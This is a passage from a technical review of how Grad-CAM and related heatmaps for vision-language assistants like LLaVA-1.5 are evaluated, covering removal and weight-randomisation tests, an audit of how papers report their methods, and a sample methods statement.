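Neither score means much without a comparison. Suppose an image has two regions, a dog's head and some grass. The probability of "dog" is 0.2 with neither visible, 0.8 with the head alone, 0.3 with the grass alone and 0.9 with both.

| Ranking | Insertion | Deletion |
|---|---|---|
| Head first | (0.2 + 0.8 + 0.9)/3 = 0.63 | (0.9 + 0.3 + 0.2)/3 = 0.47 |
| Grass first | (0.2 + 0.3 + 0.9)/3 = 0.47 | (0.9 + 0.8 + 0.2)/3 = 0.63 |

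The scores swap when the ranking is reversed. This always happens if both tests use the same fill. After the deletion test has removed the first $k$ regions, the visible ones are the last $N-k$ in the ranking, which are the first $N-k$ in the reversed ranking. The deletion curve is therefore the insertion curve of the reversed ranking, read backwards:

$$\text{Del}(\pi)=\text{Ins}(\pi^{\text{rev}}),\qquad \text{Ins}(\pi)-\text{Del}(\pi)=\text{Ins}(\pi)-\text{Ins}(\pi^{\text{rev}})$$

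where $\pi$ is the ranking and $\pi^{\text{rev}}$ is its reverse. The gap between insertion and deletion thus measures how much better a ranking is than its own reverse. A random ranking is as likely as its reverse, so its expected gap is zero for any model and any image. In the example, both expected scores are 0.55.

The converse does not hold, because a method that ranks the regions well in half the images and backwards in the other half also has an average gap near zero.

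### Grad-CAM against raw attention

Bousselham and colleagues tested DEX-AR for both overlap and faithfulness. They measured overlap on Pascal VOC, a set of photographs with outlined objects. To measure faithfulness, they replaced between 0 and 90% of the pixels with the dataset's mean colour in 5,000 ImageNet photographs and 1,000 image-question pairs from VQAv2. They then measured the perplexity of a fixed correct answer, which rises as the model finds the answer less likely, and divided it by the perplexity for the intact image. The score is the area under the curve of this ratio against the fraction of pixels replaced, so it is 0.9 if replacing pixels doesn't change the perplexity.

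One test removed the highest-ranked pixels first, and another removed the lowest-ranked first. A faithful map should score high in the first test and low in the second, while a random ranking has the same expected score in both. BakLLaVA is similar to LLaVA-1.5 but uses a different language model.

| Model | Method | IoU | Highest-ranked removed | Lowest-ranked removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaVA-1.5 | Attention | 19.10 | 2.17 | 1.01 |
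| LLaVA-1.5 | Grad-CAM | 28.90 | 1.43 | 1.10 |
| BakLLaVA | Attention | 19.56 | 11.47 | 4.36 |
| BakLLaVA | Grad-CAM | 24.36 | 7.49 | 4.39 |
| PaliGemma | Attention | 20.38 | 1.71 | 1.45 |
| PaliGemma | Grad-CAM | 22.55 | 1.74 | 0.87 |

The removal scores in the table are for ImageNet. On LLaVA-1.5 and BakLLaVA, Grad-CAM fits the objects better than raw attention does, but removing the pixels it marks brightest harms the answer less. On PaliGemma, Grad-CAM does better on both measures.

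LLaVA-1.5 may rely on evidence outside the object, which attention maps highlight and Grad-CAM misses, but the comparison cannot establish this because the overlap and removal scores come from different images.

Attention may also benefit from the shape of the holes. A map with scattered bright points puts small grey patches all over the picture, which may disturb the model more than one large hole. Integrated Gradients provides some evidence for this. On BakLLaVA it scored 13.50 when the highest-ranked pixels were removed, better than either attention or Grad-CAM, but it still scored 12.77 when the lowest-ranked pixels were removed. Since reversing the ranking barely changed the score, most of the damage can't have come from finding the right pixels.

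Scatter doesn't fully explain the attention result on LLaVA-1.5, because removing attention's lowest-ranked pixels did little harm. The gap between the two removal tests is 1.16 for attention and 0.33 for Grad-CAM, so attention's ranking contains information about which pixels the answer depends on.

The weakness may also come from this baseline's formula or from its unnamed layer, which may have been too late in the model to capture much of the image's influence.

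The results differ on VQAv2. On LLaVA-1.5, attention scored 0.88 with the highest-ranked pixels removed and 0.89 with the lowest-ranked removed, so its ranking was no better than a random one. Grad-CAM scored 0.91 and 0.77. But all eight methods scored between 0.88 and 0.93 after removing the highest-ranked pixels, close to the 0.9 that means no change. On average, the answers barely depended on the pixels that any method ranked highest, perhaps because many answers were easy to guess from the question.

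These results are a good reason not to use overlap as a substitute for faithfulness. They are weaker evidence that attention is more faithful than Grad-CAM, because the ranking of the two methods depends on the model and the dataset.

Passing a removal test also does not show that the calculation behind a map is valid. Token Activation Map relies on hidden states that cannot affect the answer in LLaVA-1.5, but it scored 1.82 on the ImageNet test that removes the highest-ranked pixels, above Grad-CAM's 1.43. This is probably because it often marks the object, and the object is often the evidence the model used.

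Agreement with human attention is another poor substitute for faithfulness. The optimised masks in *Where do Large Vision-Language Models Look at when Answering Questions?* have much better insertion and deletion scores than Grad-CAM on LLaVA-1.5, yet they agree poorly with maps of where people looked, with a rank correlation of −0.20 and an IoU of 0.01.

### LLaVA-CAM against EAGLE

Chen, Guo and colleagues compared EAGLE with LLaVA-CAM on captions of photographs. These are the scores for whole sentences:

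| Model | LLaVA-CAM insertion | LLaVA-CAM deletion | EAGLE insertion | EAGLE deletion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaVA-1.5 7B | 0.5298 | 0.5317 | 0.5970 | 0.4554 |
| Qwen2.5-VL 3B | 0.4978 | 0.5562 | 0.6479 | 0.4345 |
| Qwen2.5-VL 7B | 0.5605 | 0.5464 | 0.7006 | 0.4597 |
| InternVL3.5 4B | 0.6116 | 0.6235 | 0.7665 | 0.4650 |

If both tests filled hidden regions the same way, LLaVA-CAM's rankings were on average about as good as the same rankings reversed, and clearly worse than the reversed rankings on the smaller Qwen model. Chen, Guo and colleagues do not state what fill they used or report results for a random ranking. Their formulas treat both tests as showing the model a subset of the regions, which suggests that the fill was the same.

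The gap between LLaVA-CAM's insertion and deletion scores on LLaVA-1.5 is near zero even for the tokens that depend most on the image (0.4124 for insertion and 0.4115 for deletion). The small gap therefore can't be explained only by words that follow from the text, whose probabilities stay the same whichever regions are visible. EAGLE's gap of 0.14 on the same captions also shows that the order of the regions matters. LLaVA-CAM's brightest point fell inside the named object's outline in only 12% of cases on LLaVA-1.5, against 78% for EAGLE.

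EAGLE's advantage needs a large discount, however, because its search optimises nearly the same quantity as the tests. At each step, it adds the region that most increases

$$F(S)=f(S)+\big(1-f(V\setminus S)\big)$$

where $f$ is now a sum of probabilities over the chosen tokens. For a single token, adding $F$ over all the steps gives

$$\sum_k F(S_k)=(N+1)\,\big(\text{Ins}+1-\text{Del}\big)$$

so maximising the total is the same as maximising the gap between insertion and deletion.

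Their ablation on the 7-billion-parameter Qwen2.5-VL fits this, since each term mainly improved the test it matches. With only the first term in the objective, insertion was 0.6981 and deletion was 0.5253. With only the second, insertion was 0.6176 and deletion was 0.4613.

Chen, Guo and colleagues reasonably suggest that EAGLE indicates a potential upper bound for such methods. Its results show how much a good ranking can achieve on these tests, though it takes about 17 times as much computing time as LLaVA-CAM on LLaVA-1.5. Methods with lower scores may still be useful.

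Results for the competing methods also depend on who runs them. *Where do Large Vision-Language Models Look at when Answering Questions?* reports an insertion score of 0.811 and a deletion score of 0.366 for its own masks with LLaVA-1.5 on MMVP. When Chen, Guo and colleagues ran that method on the same model and dataset, the insertion and deletion scores were almost equal, at 0.7717 and 0.7698. The original study kept only the 35% of questions for which the image clearly mattered, removed the answer options, and rescaled the scores from 0 for the blurred image to 1 for the intact one. These choices probably account for much of the difference, but settings that suit one study's models and questions may also fail in another.

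The same study found that Grad-CAM did worse on LLaVA-1.5 than a random ranking should on all four datasets, with an insertion score of 0.441 and a deletion score of 0.679 on MMVP. If both tests used the same fill, reversing the map would have swapped these scores and made them respectable. A sign error could produce this pattern, as could bright patches in empty background. On LLaVA-OneVision, a newer model, the same baseline did better than chance, scoring 0.501 and 0.341. The description of the baseline does not name the layer, so readers can't tell from it whether the layer, the target score or the model caused the reversal.

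### What else the removal tests measure

An image with missing regions is unlike the images in the model's training data, and the fill itself may affect the model's output. In one example from Chen, Guo and colleagues, Qwen2.5-VL first answered that a photograph did not contain a truck. After some regions were removed, it reported a truck partly hidden by "a large black shape that appears to be edited into the photo".

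Blurring looks more natural but can make an image resemble a different picture. In *Where do Large Vision-Language Models Look at when Answering Questions?*, LLaVA-1.5 attributed the blurred copy of the Leonardo painting to Vincent van Gogh. A fall in the probability of "Leonardo" could therefore partly reflect evidence for van Gogh that the blurring introduced.

The choice of fill can matter more than the choice of target tokens. On MMVP, using a blank image instead of a blurred one lowered the insertion score of the study's masks from 0.811 to 0.644. Using the whole sentence instead of selected tokens lowered the score much less.

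Removal tests also use only the ranking of a map's values, so a map with values of 0.51 and 0.49 for two regions gets the same score as one with 0.99 and 0.01. *Faithfulness Evaluation for Decoder-only LLM Attributions with Controlled Retained Information* (2026), which tests explanations of text-only models, notes that this puts dense maps at a disadvantage because a little noise can reorder many similar values. Grad-CAM maps are often smooth, so the same problem may affect them.

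Finally, what the test measures can favour one target score over another. In the earlier traffic light example, removing the casing lowers the logit of "yes" more than removing the lamp does, but removing the lamp lowers the probability of "yes" more. A test that measures logits will therefore score the logit map higher, and a test that measures probabilities will score the log-probability map higher, so neither result shows that one target score is better in general.

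The map and the test can also be based on different answers. Bousselham and colleagues define their maps for the tokens the model generates, but their removal test scores a ground-truth answer. They note that models rarely write the exact ImageNet class name. If the model wrote "a bird" and the test scored "coucal", a faithful map of the model's answer could still score poorly on the test.

### Randomising the weights

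Another kind of test changes the model instead of the image. The tester replaces trained weights with random numbers, often layer by layer from the output backwards, and makes the map again for the same target. If the map hardly changes, it does not depend on what the model learned. *Gradient based Feature Attribution in Explainable AI* (2024) reports that Adebayo and colleagues, who introduced the test in 2018, found this problem in two methods, Guided Backpropagation and Guided Grad-CAM. The latter multiplies a Grad-CAM map by a Guided Backpropagation map, so its failure does not count against ordinary Grad-CAM.

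*Scaling Vision Models Does Not Consistently Improve Localisation-Based Explanation Quality* (2026) ran the test on image classifiers with photographs of pets. In vision transformers, randomising the weights generally changed the Grad-CAM maps a lot, and more so in the base-sized model than in the large one.

There is much less evidence for multimodal models. *MultiViz* (2022), a set of tools for visualising such models, reports a check based on the same idea. For the data test, it notes that the visualisations differ from one input or label to another in one trained model. This is weaker than the original test, which retrains the model on shuffled labels. There appears to be no published weight-randomisation test of Grad-CAM on a LLaVA-type assistant.

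Such a test would need care, because the same patches can stand out in the map even after the language model has lost everything it learned. Suppose the tester randomises only the language model and makes a channel-pooled map at encoder layer 23. The encoder's activations stay the same, and only the channel weights change. If the new weights form a random direction of length 1 among the 1,024 channels, their dot product with a patch vector typically has a magnitude of the vector's length divided by $\sqrt{1024}=32$. A high-norm patch of length 100 gets a value of about 3 or −3, while an ordinary patch of length 10 gets about 0.3 or −0.3. The same few high-norm patches therefore stand out before and after randomisation.

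*Playing the network backward* (2026) cites a similar general finding by Binder and colleagues, that similarity can stay deceptively high because randomisation preserves activation scales. The paper measures similarity partly by the rank correlation of absolute values. In the example above, that measure would miss the changes of sign, so the tester should also compare the signed maps. Randomising the encoder and the language model separately would show which parts of a map depend on each.

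Clearly passing a weight-randomisation check proves little about whether a map is faithful to the model. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026) calls these checks necessary but not sufficient. For example, a map with the wrong sign changes just as much as the correct one when the weights are randomised, so it would pass too.

### The missing comparison

No study from 2025 or 2026 appears to have varied only the layer or only the target score of Grad-CAM in an assistant. Bousselham and colleagues varied the layers in their own attention-based method, but measured only overlap. *Where do Large Vision-Language Models Look at when Answering Questions?* varied the tokens in the score, but used optimised masks rather than Grad-CAM. Eriksson and colleagues compared scores for Grad-CAM itself, but in image classifiers.

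The experiment would not be difficult. The 7-billion-parameter LLaVA-1.5 is a suitable model because each visual token corresponds to one patch. Reasonable target layers are encoder layers 12, 18 and 23, the projector's output, and language-model layers 4, 10, 16 and 24. The scores could be the logit, the log-odds and the difference from a named alternative. Computing channel-pooled and elementwise maps for each combination of layer and score gives 8 × 3 × 2 = 48 maps per answer. The channel-pooled maps should average gradients over the visual tokens only.

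The maps need only three backward passes per answer, one for each score, because a single pass gives the gradients at all eight layers. The tests need many more passes. With steps of 10%, insertion and deletion each need nine partly masked images per map, so 48 maps need 864 forward passes for one fill and 1,728 for two. Testing 500 answers with two fills would therefore need 864,000 passes, which take 24 hours at ten images per second. Because each pass gives all three scores, the researchers could test every map against every score and see whether a map does well only on the score it was computed from.

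The answers should be single tokens whose probability changes clearly when the image is blurred, so that the choice of words does not complicate the result. Half the questions should name the object and half should not, because the route from the image to the answer may differ between the two types. The same images should have object outlines, so that overlap and faithfulness are no longer measured on different datasets.

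Several controls are needed:

- **Random rankings.** Some should rank the patches independently, and others should come from smoothed noise, which makes holes of about the same size as a real map does.
- **A centre map.** Its brightness falls with distance from the middle of the image. Photographers tend to put the subject there, so this map may score well without any access to the model.
- **Shifted maps.** Moving each map half the image's width, with wrap-around, preserves its values and most of its shape but puts them in the wrong place.
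- **A map of activation norms.** If it scores as well as Grad-CAM at the same layer, the gradients are adding nothing.

Studies of related methods show why controls are useful. In *Decompose, Look, and Reason* (2026), masking the regions that a model's attention ranked highest lowered its accuracy on a visual benchmark by 47.3 points, while masking the same number of random regions lowered it by only 6.1, so masking alone does not explain the larger drop. *Attention Without Grounding* (2026) tested heatmaps from medical vision-language models in three ways: comparing them with shifted, distant and randomly sized boxes, comparing them with radiologists' outlines, and covering patches of the image. Every vision-language model failed at least one kind of test, while classifiers trained on chest X-rays passed all three.

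With 48 maps, the best one will look good partly by chance. The researchers should choose it using half of the images and report its scores on the other half. They should also report the full grid, because the best score may depend on the layer.

A smaller set of edited images could provide known evidence without removing any part of an image. Suppose two photographs are identical except that a traffic light's lamp is red in one and green in the other, and the model correctly answers "yes" and "no" when asked whether the light is red. The difference in the lamp must have changed the answer. For the first photograph, a map of "yes" minus "no" should peak at the lamp, and the researchers could count how often each of the 48 versions does so. This test checks only the evidence that separates the two answers, so it could complement the insertion and deletion tests but not replace them.

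## How do published studies report these choices?

Most published studies leave out details needed to reproduce their maps. The best evidence is an audit by Wall and colleagues of 175 papers that applied Grad-CAM or a closely related method to vision transformers.

### What 175 papers cited

On 17 April 2026, Wall and colleagues searched Google Scholar for papers from 2021 onwards that mentioned both Grad-CAM and vision transformers. They kept papers from three open sources: the Computer Vision Foundation's archive of conference papers, the proceedings of the machine learning conference NeurIPS, and the journal *IEEE Access*. That left about 550 candidates. They screened these by hand for papers that actually applied the method to a transformer, and added earlier works whose adaptations those papers relied on. They then sorted the 175 papers by what each cited or explained:

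| Basis for using Grad-CAM on a transformer | Papers |
|---|---|
| Cited only methods made for convolutional networks | 101 |
| Justified the adaptation or cited a work that did | 26 |
| Cited such a work without saying that they used its method | 18 |
| Cited only pytorch-grad-cam, a code library | 17 |
| Cited nothing on Grad-CAM | 13 |

Citing the original Grad-CAM paper gives readers the formula but doesn't show which part of a transformer a study used. Citing pytorch-grad-cam doesn't show this either, because users of that library choose the target layer themselves.

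The maps were only illustrations in 135 of the papers. Another 23 used them inside a larger method, for instance to propose an object's outline, and 17 took measurements from them. Fifty-four papers were about vision-language models, but some of these models, such as CLIP, don't write answers.

The counts have limits, most of which Wall and colleagues acknowledge. They left out many conferences, journals and preprints, and their data for 2026 stop in April. The search also required the words "Vision Transformer" or "ViT", which might not appear in a paper about an assistant. The audit measures how well authors describe their maps, not whether the maps are faithful.

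The categories are also based on a paper's citations, not on the details it reports. The audit's coding table has no column for the layer or the score, so some of the 101 papers may well name their layer even though the table doesn't show it.

Some of the coding is debatable too. The table lists Token Activation Map as a classification paper, although it explains text written by assistants. It also lists SurgXBench as using Grad-CAM only for visualisation and citing no version for transformers, but Cheng and colleagues calculate scores from their maps and cite LLaVA-CAM. Recoding a few papers would not affect the main result, because the largest group is almost four times the size of the group that justified its method.

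### Thirteen ways to adapt the formula

Of the 26 papers that gave a basis for their method, 13 introduced their own adaptation of Grad-CAM and the other 13 followed one of those adaptations. Eight followed the one from ALBEF, a 2021 vision-language model.

Six of the 13 adaptations use the vectors at the image patches. Four of these are channel-pooled and one is elementwise. The sixth, from a study of lung nodules, averages the gradient over the coordinates of each vector, which gives one weight per patch instead of one per channel. Taken literally, its published formula then sums the weighted vectors over all the patches, which leaves one number per coordinate and so can't produce an image of the patches.

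The other seven use attention weights, and at least five of them multiply each weight by its own gradient. ALBEF has two versions. One uses self-attention in the last layer of the vision encoder, and the other uses cross-attention between text and image in the third layer of the multimodal encoder.

These 13 papers are the best documented in the sample, but Wall and colleagues still could not identify the exact tensor in five of them. None computes its map from the hidden states of an assistant's language model, so a LLaVA user who wants such a map can't rely on a citation to any of them.

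Gaps in reporting matter most when Grad-CAM is the baseline for a new method. Chefer and colleagues, who proposed a rival method in 2021, found that gradients vanish at the patches in a classifier's final output. They instead used attention from the class token in the last layer, which they called "the best way we found". Outperforming that baseline shows only that a method is better than one version of Grad-CAM. This is also true of the baseline in *Where do Large Vision-Language Models Look at when Answering Questions?*, whose description doesn't name a layer.

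### SurgXBench and the "last layer"

In SurgXBench, Cheng and colleagues tested six vision-language models on images of keyhole surgery and measured whether each model's heatmaps marked the instruments. They report more than many authors do, but they leave out one detail that can matter a lot. Their supplement gives the exact question for naming instruments, the required answer format for describing actions, and the brightness threshold for the maps. They also link to public code.

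For LLaVA, SurgXBench differentiates the logit of one answer token with respect to features "from the last layer of the language model's decoder". This could mean the layer's input or its output. The input has a usable gradient, but the output has none at the visual tokens, so the map would be blank if the method used those tokens alone. The same wording appears in the conference version, *Supplementary Material for SurgXBench* (2026). Readers would have to check the code to find out which was used, and confirm that this code produced the published results.

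The description also leaves out which positions go into the gradient average and which piece of a word such as "grasper" supplies the logit. Cheng and colleagues say that LLaVA-CAM inspired their method, but the LLaVA-CAM formula doesn't specify the positions either, and it sums over the whole answer instead of using one token. *MCA-LLaVA* (2025) describes LLaVA-CAM as a combination of Grad-CAM and attention maps, although the published formula is a weighted sum of channels. Zhang and colleagues first posted the LLaVA-CAM paper in June 2024. It had a new subtitle and an extra author, Quan, by the time Cheng and colleagues cited it, so a citation to a preprint should name the version.

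A blank map could go unnoticed in the SurgXBench scores. The scoring rule keeps every pixel at or above a brightness cut-off and calculates what share of those pixels lies on an instrument. In a blank map every pixel equals the cut-off, so the rule keeps the whole image. The score is then the share of the image that instruments cover, which is also the average score for randomly chosen pixels.

The cut-off is also ambiguous. The supplement reports a setting of 0.8, described as selecting the brightest 20% of pixels, but the paper's formula selects the brightest 80% at that setting.

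Cheng and colleagues conclude from the maps that LLaVA "shows weaker attention alignment" when it describes surgical actions. For this task, they count a highlighted pixel as correct if it lies on the predicted instrument or in an area with a lot of motion. BLIP, a general vision-language model, scored 47.5%, and SurgVLP, a surgical one, scored 22.1%. If the motion mask covers the fastest-moving 20% of each image, as its setting of 0.8 suggests, a blank map would score at least 20%. A blank map would therefore also show weak alignment, so the conclusion about LLaVA is hard to interpret without knowing which tensor the maps were computed from.

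The comparison between models is also flawed because their heatmaps come from different methods. The surgical models have convolutional encoders, and their maps come from ordinary Grad-CAM, while CLIP's come from a method that traces gradient-weighted attention through its layers. Some of the difference in alignment could come from the methods rather than the models.

Cheng and colleagues cautiously describe the LLaVA maps as a "soft interpretability measure". They base their stronger claim, that LLaVA relies too much on text, on two other analyses. When they added up attention weights, text received 91 to 92% of the total for all six word pieces in their table. When they used CLEANN, a method that infers causal links between tokens from attention, text dominated for only one of the six. The conference supplement gives different CLEANN results for some of the same pieces. For "gr", from "grasper",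 the share of text is 29% there and 0% in the preprint, and neither version explains the difference.

### Picking the map after seeing it

An author who doesn't have to report the layer can choose it after looking at the maps. Wall and colleagues call this freedom "researcher degrees of freedom", a term that *Making Uncertainty Visible* (2026) traces to a paper on research methods by Simmons and colleagues. An honest author might try the last layer, get a blank map, assume that the code has a bug, and keep changing the layer until the map highlights the dog in the image, then stop because the code seems to work.

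Suppose that each version of the map has a 10% chance of peaking on the dog, whatever the model relied on. With 20 independent versions, the chance that at least one peaks there is

$$1-0.9^{20}\approx 0.88$$

Maps from neighbouring layers resemble each other, so the real chance is lower. But an author can still choose from many maps, as with the 144 of one terrier, and can also choose among photographs.

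One safeguard is to fix the layer, score and formula before making the published maps. Researchers can choose these using a small set of images, then draw the published examples at random from the remaining images. This prevents cherry-picking, but *Perspectives on Machine Learning from Psychology's Reproducibility Crisis* (2021) points out that a plan made in advance still tests only one set of choices. It can't show whether another reasonable choice would have changed the conclusion.

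Multiverse analysis, a method from psychology and the social sciences, addresses that. *Making Uncertainty Visible* describes four steps: list the decisions, find legitimate alternatives for each, remove invalid combinations, and run the analysis on every remaining combination. For Grad-CAM on LLaVA-1.5, the third step would remove the output of language-model layer 32 and other places that have no gradient.

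Showing every remaining map would not help readers much. *Agentic Path Maps* (2026) warns that numerous or poorly justified alternatives can hide real effects. Three or four layers, each with a stated reason, are probably enough for a paper, and the full set can go in an appendix.

Disagreement between layers also needs more careful interpretation than disagreement between statistical analyses, which are usually different ways to answer the same question. A map from the projector's output and one from language-model layer 10 can differ even if both are correct, because the second leaves out image information that the text tokens received in earlier layers. If the maps agree, the author can at least say that the result doesn't depend on which of the two layers was used.

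### What authors should state

Wall and colleagues do not recommend a particular version of Grad-CAM. They ask authors to state:

- the layer and the type of representation, such as patch vectors or attention weights;
- the score, and whether it comes before or after the softmax;
- what happens to tokens that have no place in the image, such as the class token;
- which dimensions the method averages, sums or discards, including attention heads;
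- how the values become a picture.

They also ask that the claim match the representation, since a map of attention weights and a map of patch vectors explain different things. Authors who are short of space can cite another work that defines all of these, as long as they explain any changes. Reviewers should ask for missing details, especially in medicine, where a heatmap may affect how much readers trust a model.

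An assistant requires more detail than an image classifier:

| What to state | Why it matters |
|---|---|
| Checkpoint and software version | Tensor names and image handling can change |
| Exact prompt and the order of image and text | The order determines whether visual tokens can draw on the question |
| Answer text, target token and position of its logits | An error of one position explains a different token |
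| Score, including any comparison token | Different scores can reverse the ranking of patches |
| Tensor name, input or output, and whether layers count from 0 or 1 | "Last layer" can mean a usable tensor or a blank map |
| Positions in the gradient average | Including text positions can change which patches are bright |
| Mapping from tokens to pixels, including padding and cropping | A misplaced map can look normal |
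| Number format | Rounding can erase or distort the gradient |
| ReLU and scaling | Scaling can make a very weak map look strong |

### A sample methods statement

The following statement is for an imaginary study that runs the 7-billion-parameter LLaVA-1.5 on 500 street photographs. The layer and score are examples, and another study could use different ones.

> We used the Hugging Face checkpoint llava-1.5-7b-hf, and our code repository records its revision and all library versions. We padded each photograph to a square and resized it to 336 × 336 pixels. The prompt used the checkpoint's chat template without system text, and contained the image followed by "Is the traffic light red? Answer yes or no." We explain the first answer token, using the logits at the last position of the prompt. The score is the logit of "Yes" minus the logit of "No", whichever the model answered, and each is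 the single token that includes the preceding space. The target layer is the output of `multi_modal_projector`, which has 576 visual tokens and 4,096 channels. We ran one forward pass over the prompt, with the cache off, and one backward pass, both in 32-bit precision. We averaged the gradients over the 576 visual tokens only, to get one weight per channel, and computed the weighted sum of channels at each token. We arranged these sums row by row in a 24 × 24 grid, where each cell covers 14 × 14 pixels of the resized image. We then set negative values to zero, enlarged the grid by bilinear interpolation, removed the padding and resized the map to fit the original photograph. For display, we divided each map by its maximum, which we print beside it, and left all-zero maps blank. We chose the layer and score using 20 photographs, which we then excluded, and drew the published examples at random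 from the other 480. The appendix shows the same examples with the outputs of encoder layer 14 and language-model layer 10 as targets, counting layers from 1. We interpret a bright cell as a visual token whose content favoured "Yes" over "No", not as proof that the pixels in that cell did.

For a longer answer, the authors would also need to give the full generated text, list the tokens in the score with their weights, and explain how they selected them. They should add that the gradients come from a second pass over the finished answer. For a model that cuts images into tiles, they would have to replace the sentence about the 24 × 24 grid with the order of the tiles and say what they did with the thumbnail.
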